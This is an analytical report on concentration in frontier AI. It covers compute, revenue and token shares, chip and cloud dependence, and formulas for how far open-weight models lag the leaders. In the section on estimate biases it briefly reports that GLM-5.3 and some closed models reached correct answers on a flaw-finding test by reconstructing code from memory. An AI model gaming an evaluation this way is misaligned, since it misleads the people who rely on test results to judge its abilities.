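Patel also wonders whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell the two leaders enough of their chips to give them 70 or 80 percent of new compute in 2028. He thinks the leaders would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $15 million now, because anyone can currently rent chips, download Moonshot's Kimi and make a profit. He also thinks safety rules could make those prices harder to afford by keeping the leaders' best models off the market.

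Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle to expanding AI compute. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts the company's spending commitments at about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments, with about $70 billion due within a year.

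Even if the illustration came true, there would still be more than one developer. If two equal leaders had 42 percent each and the remaining users were all small, the HHI would be about 3,550, which is an effective number of 2.8.

### Revenue and tokens

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports on an analysis of 34 AI startups in which Anthropic and OpenAI had 89 percent of the revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* puts Anthropic's share at about half. If Anthropic has 50 percent, OpenAI has 39 percent and the other 32 companies split the rest, the HHI is about 4,000 and the effective number of companies is 2.5.

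The calculation covers only startups, so it leaves out Google and Meta, but it includes companies that sell applications built on other developers' models. The two leaders have a smaller share of revenue from all generative AI, a little over half. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026 and cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole market.

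Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't quite comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The difference was modest in 2025, when the cloud providers' share came to 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

Revenue also shows how an HHI can hide a change of leader. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $67 billion a year and OpenAI about $50 billion. The HHI for these two companies alone fell from about 6,200 to 5,100. It would have fallen by the same amount if the two rates had been swapped and OpenAI had still led.

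Chinese developers earn a small share of the revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, the asset manager Evli gives a much lower figure of about 1 percent, but it considers only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch covers more firms and includes their indirect AI revenue from cloud services and advertising.

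The Chinese share is far larger when measured in tokens. Hindustan Times reports that in May 2026 customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally. In June, American use rose by two thirds and Chinese use tripled, which would give the Chinese developers about 64 percent of the two groups' combined tokens. Evli cites 48 percent for the end of June, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* gives 56 or 61 percent, depending on whether it counts only models with an identified developer. These estimates use different denominators, but all are many times the Chinese share of revenue.

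Price explains much of the difference. In tests by Artificial Analysis, an average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Claude Fable. Suppose a company sends 60 of every 100 tasks to DeepSeek and 40 to Fable. It spends $2.40 on DeepSeek and $110 on Fable, so DeepSeek's model handles most of the tasks but accounts for about 2 percent of the bill.

DeepSeek might not receive even the $2.40, because any cloud provider can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Hindustan Times found one that charged $0.18 per million tokens for a DeepSeek model when DeepSeek itself charged $0.28. Those tokens count as use of a Chinese model, but the revenue goes to the cloud provider. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes how developers within China attract customers with free or cheap access and earn money through cloud platforms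 and project contracts.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models. Wing VC notes that people use far more tokens directly in ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao than through OpenRouter. U.S. businesses have been slower to adopt open-weight models. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from the finance company Ramp showing that 6.1 percent of businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 used platforms that offer open-weight models, up from 4.5 percent in January.

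But Chinese models are also heavily used outside OpenRouter. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, cites a Chinese official who put their daily use at about 140 trillion tokens in March. Use within China may be concentrated, too. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that Doubao was processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day by December 2025, which would be over a third of the March total even without further growth.

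Revenue is more useful than token counts for forecasting who can pay for the next large training run. Caixin reports that Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million yuan, and that several Chinese startups had stopped developing their own foundation models as costs rose. Token counts better show which models people depend on, and so how far one model's mistakes could spread. A forecast of concentration based on revenue and a forecast of diffusion based on tokens may both be right.

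### Shared clouds, chips and owners

The figures so far count each developer as a separate user of compute, regardless of who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, though its newsletter gives about two thirds. All except Meta rent chips to other companies.

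OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's came mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, but DeepMind used only about 1.6 million. Many of the rest weren't running yet, and about half of Google's AI compute served its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

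In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, for which it may pay up to $15 billion a year. The agreement also covers part of Colossus 2. Moving 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the HHI from 2,220 to about 2,360, making the field more concentrated by use but not by ownership. SpaceX would also gain some power over a competitor.

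An HHI can also measure this kind of dependence. Anthropic's four largest commitments are about $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. Counted separately, the four suppliers give an HHI of about 2,560, equivalent to 3.9 equal suppliers. But Broadcom supplies Google-designed chips. If all of the Broadcom money is for those chips, Google's technology or cloud accounts for 55 percent of the four commitments, and the effective number of suppliers drops to 2.5.

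Some suppliers are also part-owners. Google reportedly holds about 14 percent of Anthropic, according to The State of AI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from Amazon's filings, that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon also provides Anthropic with a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon trains its own models too, so it competes with Anthropic.

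Anthropic, Google and Amazon still count as separate developers. They train separate models, and a minority stake doesn't let Google decide what Anthropic builds. The dependence is also mutual, since a supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose one of its largest customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it has deliberately spread its compute across several providers.

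Anthropic's and DeepMind's chances of staying at the frontier are less independent, because a shortage of Google's chips could set both back. Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their main supplier in a given year. The chance that both lose theirs is 1 percent if they have separate suppliers whose troubles are unrelated, but could be as high as 10 percent if they share one. A forecaster who multiplies separate survival probabilities for Anthropic and DeepMind will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that they fall behind together.

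OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, DeepMind mostly on Google's, and about half of Anthropic's capacity in 2025 was probably Amazon's Trainium2, so a fault in one design wouldn't stop all three. But the most advanced chips all require lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Patel expects the supply of those machines to limit how fast everyone can expand.

Chinese developers are building the most separate supply chain. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, measured by rated performance. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese-made processors, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February 2026. If Meituan's claim is true, a company outside the American chip and cloud network can train a model only months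 behind the frontier.

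## Measuring how far followers lag behind the leaders

An analyst can measure how far a follower is behind the leader in time or in score. The horizontal gap is the time since a leader first had the score that the follower has now. The vertical gap is the difference between their scores today. If $F(t)$ is the best score that any leader had reached by date $t$, and $s$ is the follower's score on that date, then the two gaps are

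$$L = t - t_s \qquad\qquad V = F(t) - s$$

where $L$ is the horizontal gap, $V$ is the vertical gap and $t_s$ is the first date on which $F$ reached $s$.

The vertical gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given date. The horizontal gap is the number of days since a leader first released a model that matched or beat the follower's score.

Raschka measured both the score gap and the time lag for 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index meant for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first proprietary model to reach Kimi's score, 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, putting it 45 points and 177 days behind. Ergo was only 14 points below Kimi but 84 days further back, because the leaders' best score rises in steps and the two models fall on different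 steps.

The horizontal gap measures how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. Nobody can yet know how long followers will take to reach 368. An average over the levels followers have already matched leaves out the levels they haven't, some of which may take much longer to match.

### Open-weight models on general indices

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, they trailed by an average of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times the gap closed completely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

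In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year and that the gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the 2025 study's interval and the method had changed. The 2025 study averaged the lag over score levels, while the 2026 study calculated a lag for each day and averaged over days.

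The two gaps in the 2026 study also seem inconsistent. At about 15 points a year, the leaders would need more than six months, not four, to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Epoch therefore measures the lag from when a leader became clearly better than the follower, which is later than when a leader first reached the follower's score. Epoch makes no such allowance when it measures the vertical gap. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months, which is close to what a gap of 8 points would imply.

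In Epoch's scores for 28 May 2026, the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the best open model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The first closed model to reach Kimi's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 191 days earlier. But Kimi's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159. If Kimi is counted as level with every leader up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December, the lag is measured from the next record, on 5 February, and falls to 112 days. The gap in scores is nearly 8 points either way.

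Uneven progress adds to the mismatch, because the average rate fits neither the plateaus nor the jumps. The record stayed at about 150 for 103 days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then rose by more than 3 points on the day Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch's stricter figure of six months is the better comparison for Raschka's lags, since neither allows for uncertainty. His lags at release range from about two to six months: 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1-405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Ergo. Llama 3.1-405B lagged by 71 days on his index but not at all on Epoch's, so the measured lag can depend a lot on the choice of index.

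Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a vertical gap of only 5 ECI points on 1 September 2026 and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. The drop from 8 to 5 points does not establish a trend, because the gap in Epoch's scores ranged from about 6 to 9.5 points during the first five months of 2026, depending on who had released a model most recently.

Mozilla also uses METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and the rates look too uncertain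 to extrapolate.

### Catch-up times in different eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history into three eras and choose four benchmarks typical of each. They object to using a single set throughout because a benchmark separates models well for a year or two, until the best ones get nearly everything right. They scale the scores so that the best on each benchmark is 100, and a model's composite is the average of its four scaled scores.

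In the early era, Meta's Llama-2-70B had a composite score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models closed that gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B. The reasoning era began that September with OpenAI's o1-preview, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

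Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for that pattern, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. The time fell by almost half if the agent era starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but by less than a third if it starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their own tests.

Their measurement also ends when an open model matches the first closed model of the era, by which time the leaders have released newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. A follower that took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era was therefore about two releases behind, while one that takes 4.8 to 6 months in the agent era is three or four behind. Catching up faster with an old model doesn't prove that followers have gained ground,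 though they haven't necessarily lost any, because each release may now be a smaller step.

The measures differ widely on when DeepSeek caught up with o1. On Raschka's index, R1 matched o1-preview when R1 was released in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. On the benchmarks chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, DeepSeek didn't catch up until its May update. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models still hadn't matched o1's advance after 11 months. A forecaster who wants to know when a capability will spread should use a test of that capability where one exists.

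### Cybersecurity

Several groups have tested how far open models lag behind the leaders in cybersecurity, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download similar tools. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

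The simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a long attack on its own. One of them requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It's also hard to tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

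AISI's overall estimate of the lag is 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar lag of 4–8 months for AI in general, based on outside data.

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, was at a level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is at the top of AISI's range, but the tests and models differ, so it doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

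### Lags between closed American developers

The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of whether one developer is pulling away from its closest rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all stay six months ahead of Moonshot while one of them pulled further ahead of the other two. A better test is how long each closed developer takes to match a score that another has already reached. No published study seems to track this, but the ECI scores and release dates in Epoch AI's May 2026 data are enough for a rough calculation.

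| Model | Release date | ECI | First rival at that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 109 days |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | None | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | None before that day | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | None | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 62 days |
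| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | None | 0 |

By the same rule, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind at its release on 20 April. None of the closed models in the table was that far behind, and several had no lag. Google led with Gemini 3 Pro for 23 days before OpenAI passed it. OpenAI then lost the lead to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and regained it two weeks later. At the end of May, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of each other.

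The calculation is crude because each score could be wrong by several points, so a one-point lead means little. Some of the lags would probably disappear under Epoch's 5 percent test. Still, if one developer had been pulling away, its rivals' lags should have grown from release to release. Anthropic's lag didn't rise steadily, going from 109 days to 0 and then to 56, and the OpenAI and Google models in the table had no lag.

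Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a security flaw. It was also the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and AISI dates both models' jumps to April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's performance as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in this case lasted weeks, while open models were still months behind both.

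### Biases in the estimates

In a 2026 comparison, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The lag was measured at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, as the number of months between the first closed model to pass a threshold and the first open one. A longer lag on private benchmarks is what we would expect if followers tune harder for public ones and so look closer than they are.

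On both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The trend is more credible because it appears in two separate sets of benchmarks, but it conflicts with the shrinking lags reported by AISI and by Cloutier and colleagues. The difference in lag between public and private benchmarks is harder to interpret, because the private ones also test different skills. All three reasoning benchmarks, where the lag was longest, were private.

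Keeping the questions private doesn't fully solve the problem. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, reconstructing the original code from memory had helped the model. Closed models did this too. Memorisation inflates the scores of both leaders and followers, so it shortens the measured lag only if followers benefit more than leaders do.

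Poor hosting makes followers look further behind than they are. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they test open models through other hosting companies, which sometimes run the models with subtle faults that lower their scores. This could account for part of the extra lag on private benchmarks. AISI made no special effort to optimise the performance of open models, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. Some private tests may also favour the leaders, since OpenAI has had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark.

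Unreleased systems hide part of the leaders' advantage. Raschka counts only proprietary models that the public can use, and Epoch counts only models with enough public results. If $d$ is the time between the end of training and release, then

$$L_{\text{trained}} = L_{\text{released}} + d_{\text{leader}} - d_{\text{follower}}$$

Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic took about 114 days to release Fable, the public version. Suppose a leader releases its model 114 days after training ends, and a follower releases its own after 30. If the follower's release comes 64 days after the leader's, the follower finished training 148 days after the leader did.

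Release dates are the right basis for estimating when the public will get a capability, but judging whether a developer could use its best system to outpace rivals requires the date its training ended, which outsiders rarely know. Delays between the end of training and release distort comparisons over time less, provided their length stays about the same. GPT-4's long delay suggests that such delays are at least not new.

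Measuring only on release days makes the lag look shorter, because a follower is never closer to the leaders than on the day it releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days at its release on 4 November 2026 to 93 by 3 December, although its score hadn't changed. If followers release a new best model every $R$ days and each is $L_0$ days behind at release, the average lag is

$$L_0 + \frac{R}{2}$$

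With $L_0 = 64$ and $R = 60$, the average lag is 94 days, and the lag just before the next release is 124 days. Epoch's 2026 study avoids this bias by measuring the lag every day.

Most of these biases make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Six months seems a better central estimate of the lag in open models' general capability in 2026 than Epoch's headline figure of four, and eight or more is plausible for unfamiliar work. Scores can also fail to reflect what users care about. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet their firm still preferred Fable for daily work.

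### How a constant lag can hide a widening gap

If the leaders' score rises at a steady rate $r$, the vertical gap is roughly the rate times the lag:

$$V \approx rL$$

When capability improves by 15 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by 5 points. If progress speeds up to 60 points a year, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research, the same four-month lag becomes a 20-point gap in capability, four times as large. To stay within 5 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month.

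A moderate lag can mean a large gap in scores on a test where models are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best scores on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and that open models trailed by about seven months. If progress was steady, seven months was worth about 36 percentage points, the difference between scoring 80 percent and 44 percent.

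The gap can widen even if progress doesn't speed up, because some measures grow exponentially. In Mozilla's fit, a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. At that ratio, the open model's limit is about 7 hours when the closed model's is 12, and about 55 hours when the closed model's is 96, so the difference grows from 5 hours to 41.

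A sudden advance has the same effect. Shortly before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it too trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI tested it on flaws in the Chrome browser. AISI warns that it can't use its lag estimate to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

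A short, stable horizontal gap supports the diffusion account. But a developer could still win most of the customers, or do much more of its research with AI, if a lead of a few months gave it a large enough advantage in capability. A forecast that the lag will stay at four to six months is therefore incomplete without a forecast of how much the leaders will improve in that time.

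## Modelling how capabilities spread

Open-weight developers have stayed about four to six months behind the leaders while training with far less compute. This is partly because training to any given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model the effects of this falling cost in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

In their model, a developer spends $i$ dollars on a training run. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, $f_h(i)$, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, $p$:

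$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big) = f_c(i)$$

Over time, chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Pilz and colleagues call the combination compute efficiency. It can improve quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

### The access and performance effects

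Suppose a developer gains a new capability once its annual spending multiplied by efficiency reaches 100. A large company spends 50 units a year, a smaller one spends 10 and a university group spends 1. Efficiency starts at 1 and doubles every year. The large company gets the capability after one year, the smaller company after four and the university group after seven. By then, the large company's spending multiplied by efficiency is 6,400, which is 64 times what the capability requires.

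Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given capability the access effect, and the rise in what each budget can buy the performance effect. Both follow from the same improvement because a single curve relates spending to performance, and better efficiency moves the whole curve. An improvement that lets the smaller company match an old record also lets the large company set a new one. In the example, the large company's budget is always fifty times the university group's.

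The model therefore predicts that each capability will spread and that whoever spends most will keep a lead. The lead shrinks only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which classifiers have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to build models with dangerous capabilities, such as automating cyberattacks, and that many others will be able to build them later. They allow for exceptions among specialised models. Training AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and similar biological tools could be dangerous without being expensive to train.

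The first developer to build a dangerous model may also not be the first to notice the danger. If it tests poorly, it may release the model before anyone knows what the model can do, and a malicious user could find out first. Even with good testing, governments and defenders can prepare only in the time between the leader's discovery of the capability and its spread.

### A formula for the lag

A few more assumptions turn the model into an estimate of that time. Let the leader's training compute start at $C$ and grow by a factor $g$ each year, and let the follower always have $1/R$ of the leader's compute. Algorithms improve by a factor $a$ each year for both. Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the leader and follower have

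$$E_L(t) = C\,(ga)^t \qquad\qquad E_F(t) = \frac{C\,(ga)^t}{R}$$

The follower's lag, $L$, is the number of years since the leader had the follower's present effective compute. Setting $E_F(t) = E_L(t - L)$ gives $(ga)^L = R$, so

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (ga)}$$

With $R = 10$, $g = 4$ and $a = 3$, the lag is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. A lag of four months would require $R = 12^{1/3}$, or about 2.3. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that trails by only four months must therefore be getting a factor of about 4 from somewhere else. If the true lag is six months, the factor is about 3.

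The value of $a$ is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues cite two old measurements, both from image recognition. The only recent figure to hand is Amazon's own estimate of a 19.6-fold gain for Ergo over Kimi K2, a model about 17 months older. That would be 8.5-fold a year, but it is based on a single pair of models from different developers.

| Yearly gain from algorithms, $a$ | Basis | Lag when $R = 10$ | Missing factor, four-month lag | Missing factor, six-month lag |
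|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 14 months | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 12 months | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | Illustration | 11 months | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 8.5 | Amazon's comparison | 8 months | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Faster algorithmic progress explains some of the short lag, but even the highest value leaves a gap.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, with no separate role for data or skill. It also assumes that each developer trains from scratch, that progress is smooth and has no ceiling, and that leaders and followers release their models equally promptly.

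Two other assumptions are easy to relax. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the lag gets about 1.4 months longer every year. And if the follower learns of each algorithmic advance $d$ years late but gets a multiplier $m$ from other sources, the lag becomes

$$L = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a - \ln m}{\ln (ga)}$$

With $a = 3$ and $g = 4$, a six-month delay in learning about algorithms adds about 2.7 months to the lag. The missing factor in the table is the value of $m$ without this delay.

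Faster growth in compute shortens the lag without making the follower stronger relative to the leader. If $g$ rises from 4 to 8, the lag for $R = 10$ falls from 11 months to 9, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute.

A small group whose spending doesn't grow has to wait much longer. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Combined with $a = 3$, this cuts the cost of training a model with a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A group that can afford only a thousandth of what the leader spent would have to wait nearly five years before it could train an equivalent model, though it could use the leader's model immediately if someone published the weights.

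### Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4

The formula can't explain a case in data published by Epoch AI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out 202 days earlier and took an estimated 86 times as much compute.

| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$, speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.8 |
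| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

If better algorithms were the whole explanation, they would have had to improve at a yearly rate of

$$86^{365/202} \approx 3{,}000$$

At $a = 3$, they would have improved by a factor of only 1.8 in 202 days, leaving a factor of 47 to explain.

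The passage of time can't be the main reason, because Alibaba released Qwen3-235B just 16 days after Grok 4, and it scored less than 2 points lower with about a hundredth of the estimated compute. Grok 4 is probably an unusual case. GPT-5, released four weeks after Grok 4, scored higher with an estimated eighth of the compute, so either Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is too high or xAI got unusually little from its training run. An overestimate could be the whole explanation only if it were enormous. Even if Grok 4 took a tenth of the listed compute, algorithms would still have had to improve about 49-fold a year.

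Errors in the scores matter less. GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released the same week, and scored 9 points higher. At that rate, a 3-point error corresponds to a little more than a twofold difference in compute.

GPT-5 is a better comparison for Kimi K2.5. It used about 11 times as much compute and came out 173 days earlier. Adjusting for threefold yearly progress in algorithms and for Kimi's slightly lower score leaves a roughly fourfold difference in compute unexplained. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is also speculative, but an older pair gives a similar result. In May 2025 an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet 93 days after its release, with about an eighth of the compute. The same adjustment for algorithms leaves a roughly sixfold difference. Epoch rates its estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute as "likely", a more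 reliable grade than "speculative".

The followers may have trained on stronger models' outputs, tuned more heavily for public benchmarks, used more compute to answer each question or found better methods. Access to a stronger model doesn't seem to be enough alone. OpenAI could learn from its own best models when it made gpt-oss-120b, yet Qwen3-235B scored 5 points higher with the same training compute. But the two scores' margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may not have wanted its free model to be as strong as possible.

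### Published methods and departing staff

A follower can get the missing factor from the leader's published research, its former employees, its weights or its outputs. Publication was the main route for GPT-3. OpenAI described the model in 2020 without releasing the weights, so anyone who wanted their own copy had to train it, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, formed to replicate GPT-3, but its GPT-NeoX-20B fell short of that model, as did the Chinese model PanGu-α. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an open model that it described as comparable to GPT-3. Evidently, replication required compute and engineering as well as a published method. But the cost was falling. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing, and in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

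Some apparent copying may also be independent discovery. Two developers that start from the same earlier research can reach the same result without either learning from the other. In that case, one developer's secrecy wouldn't slow the other.

Leading AI companies can close this channel by publishing less, and they have been doing so. OpenAI released details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that, as a result, advances were spreading mainly when employees changed companies. They don't estimate how fast advances spread this way. A company can pay people to stay or show fewer of them the whole method, but researchers who leave will still know which experiments failed.

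Knowing what failed could be worth a lot, because most research compute goes to experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three developers spent on the runs that produced released models with their total spending on research compute. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese developers.

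In the extreme case, a follower that needed no experiments could afford OpenAI's final runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget. If a follower had a tenth of the budget and spent the same percentage of it on final runs as MiniMax, it could afford final runs about a quarter the size of OpenAI's, and the formula would give a lag of 7 months instead of 11.

But MiniMax's percentage may not reflect copying. It is high largely because of a family of video models, and falls to about 12 percent without them. Z.ai is also a follower, and its percentage is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error. Even without a leak, a follower can run fewer experiments because it knows that a leader has already made something work.

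### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can have its capabilities as soon as they download the files. Pilz and colleagues stress that the release is irreversible.

Developers and governments can still stop the next release. According to Hindustan Times, some American officials wanted to put Chinese model-makers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models. China's government was reportedly considering limits on foreigners' access, which could include blocking people abroad from downloading Chinese weights. Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, Beijing could probably do more than Washington to cut off the rest of the world's access to open models.
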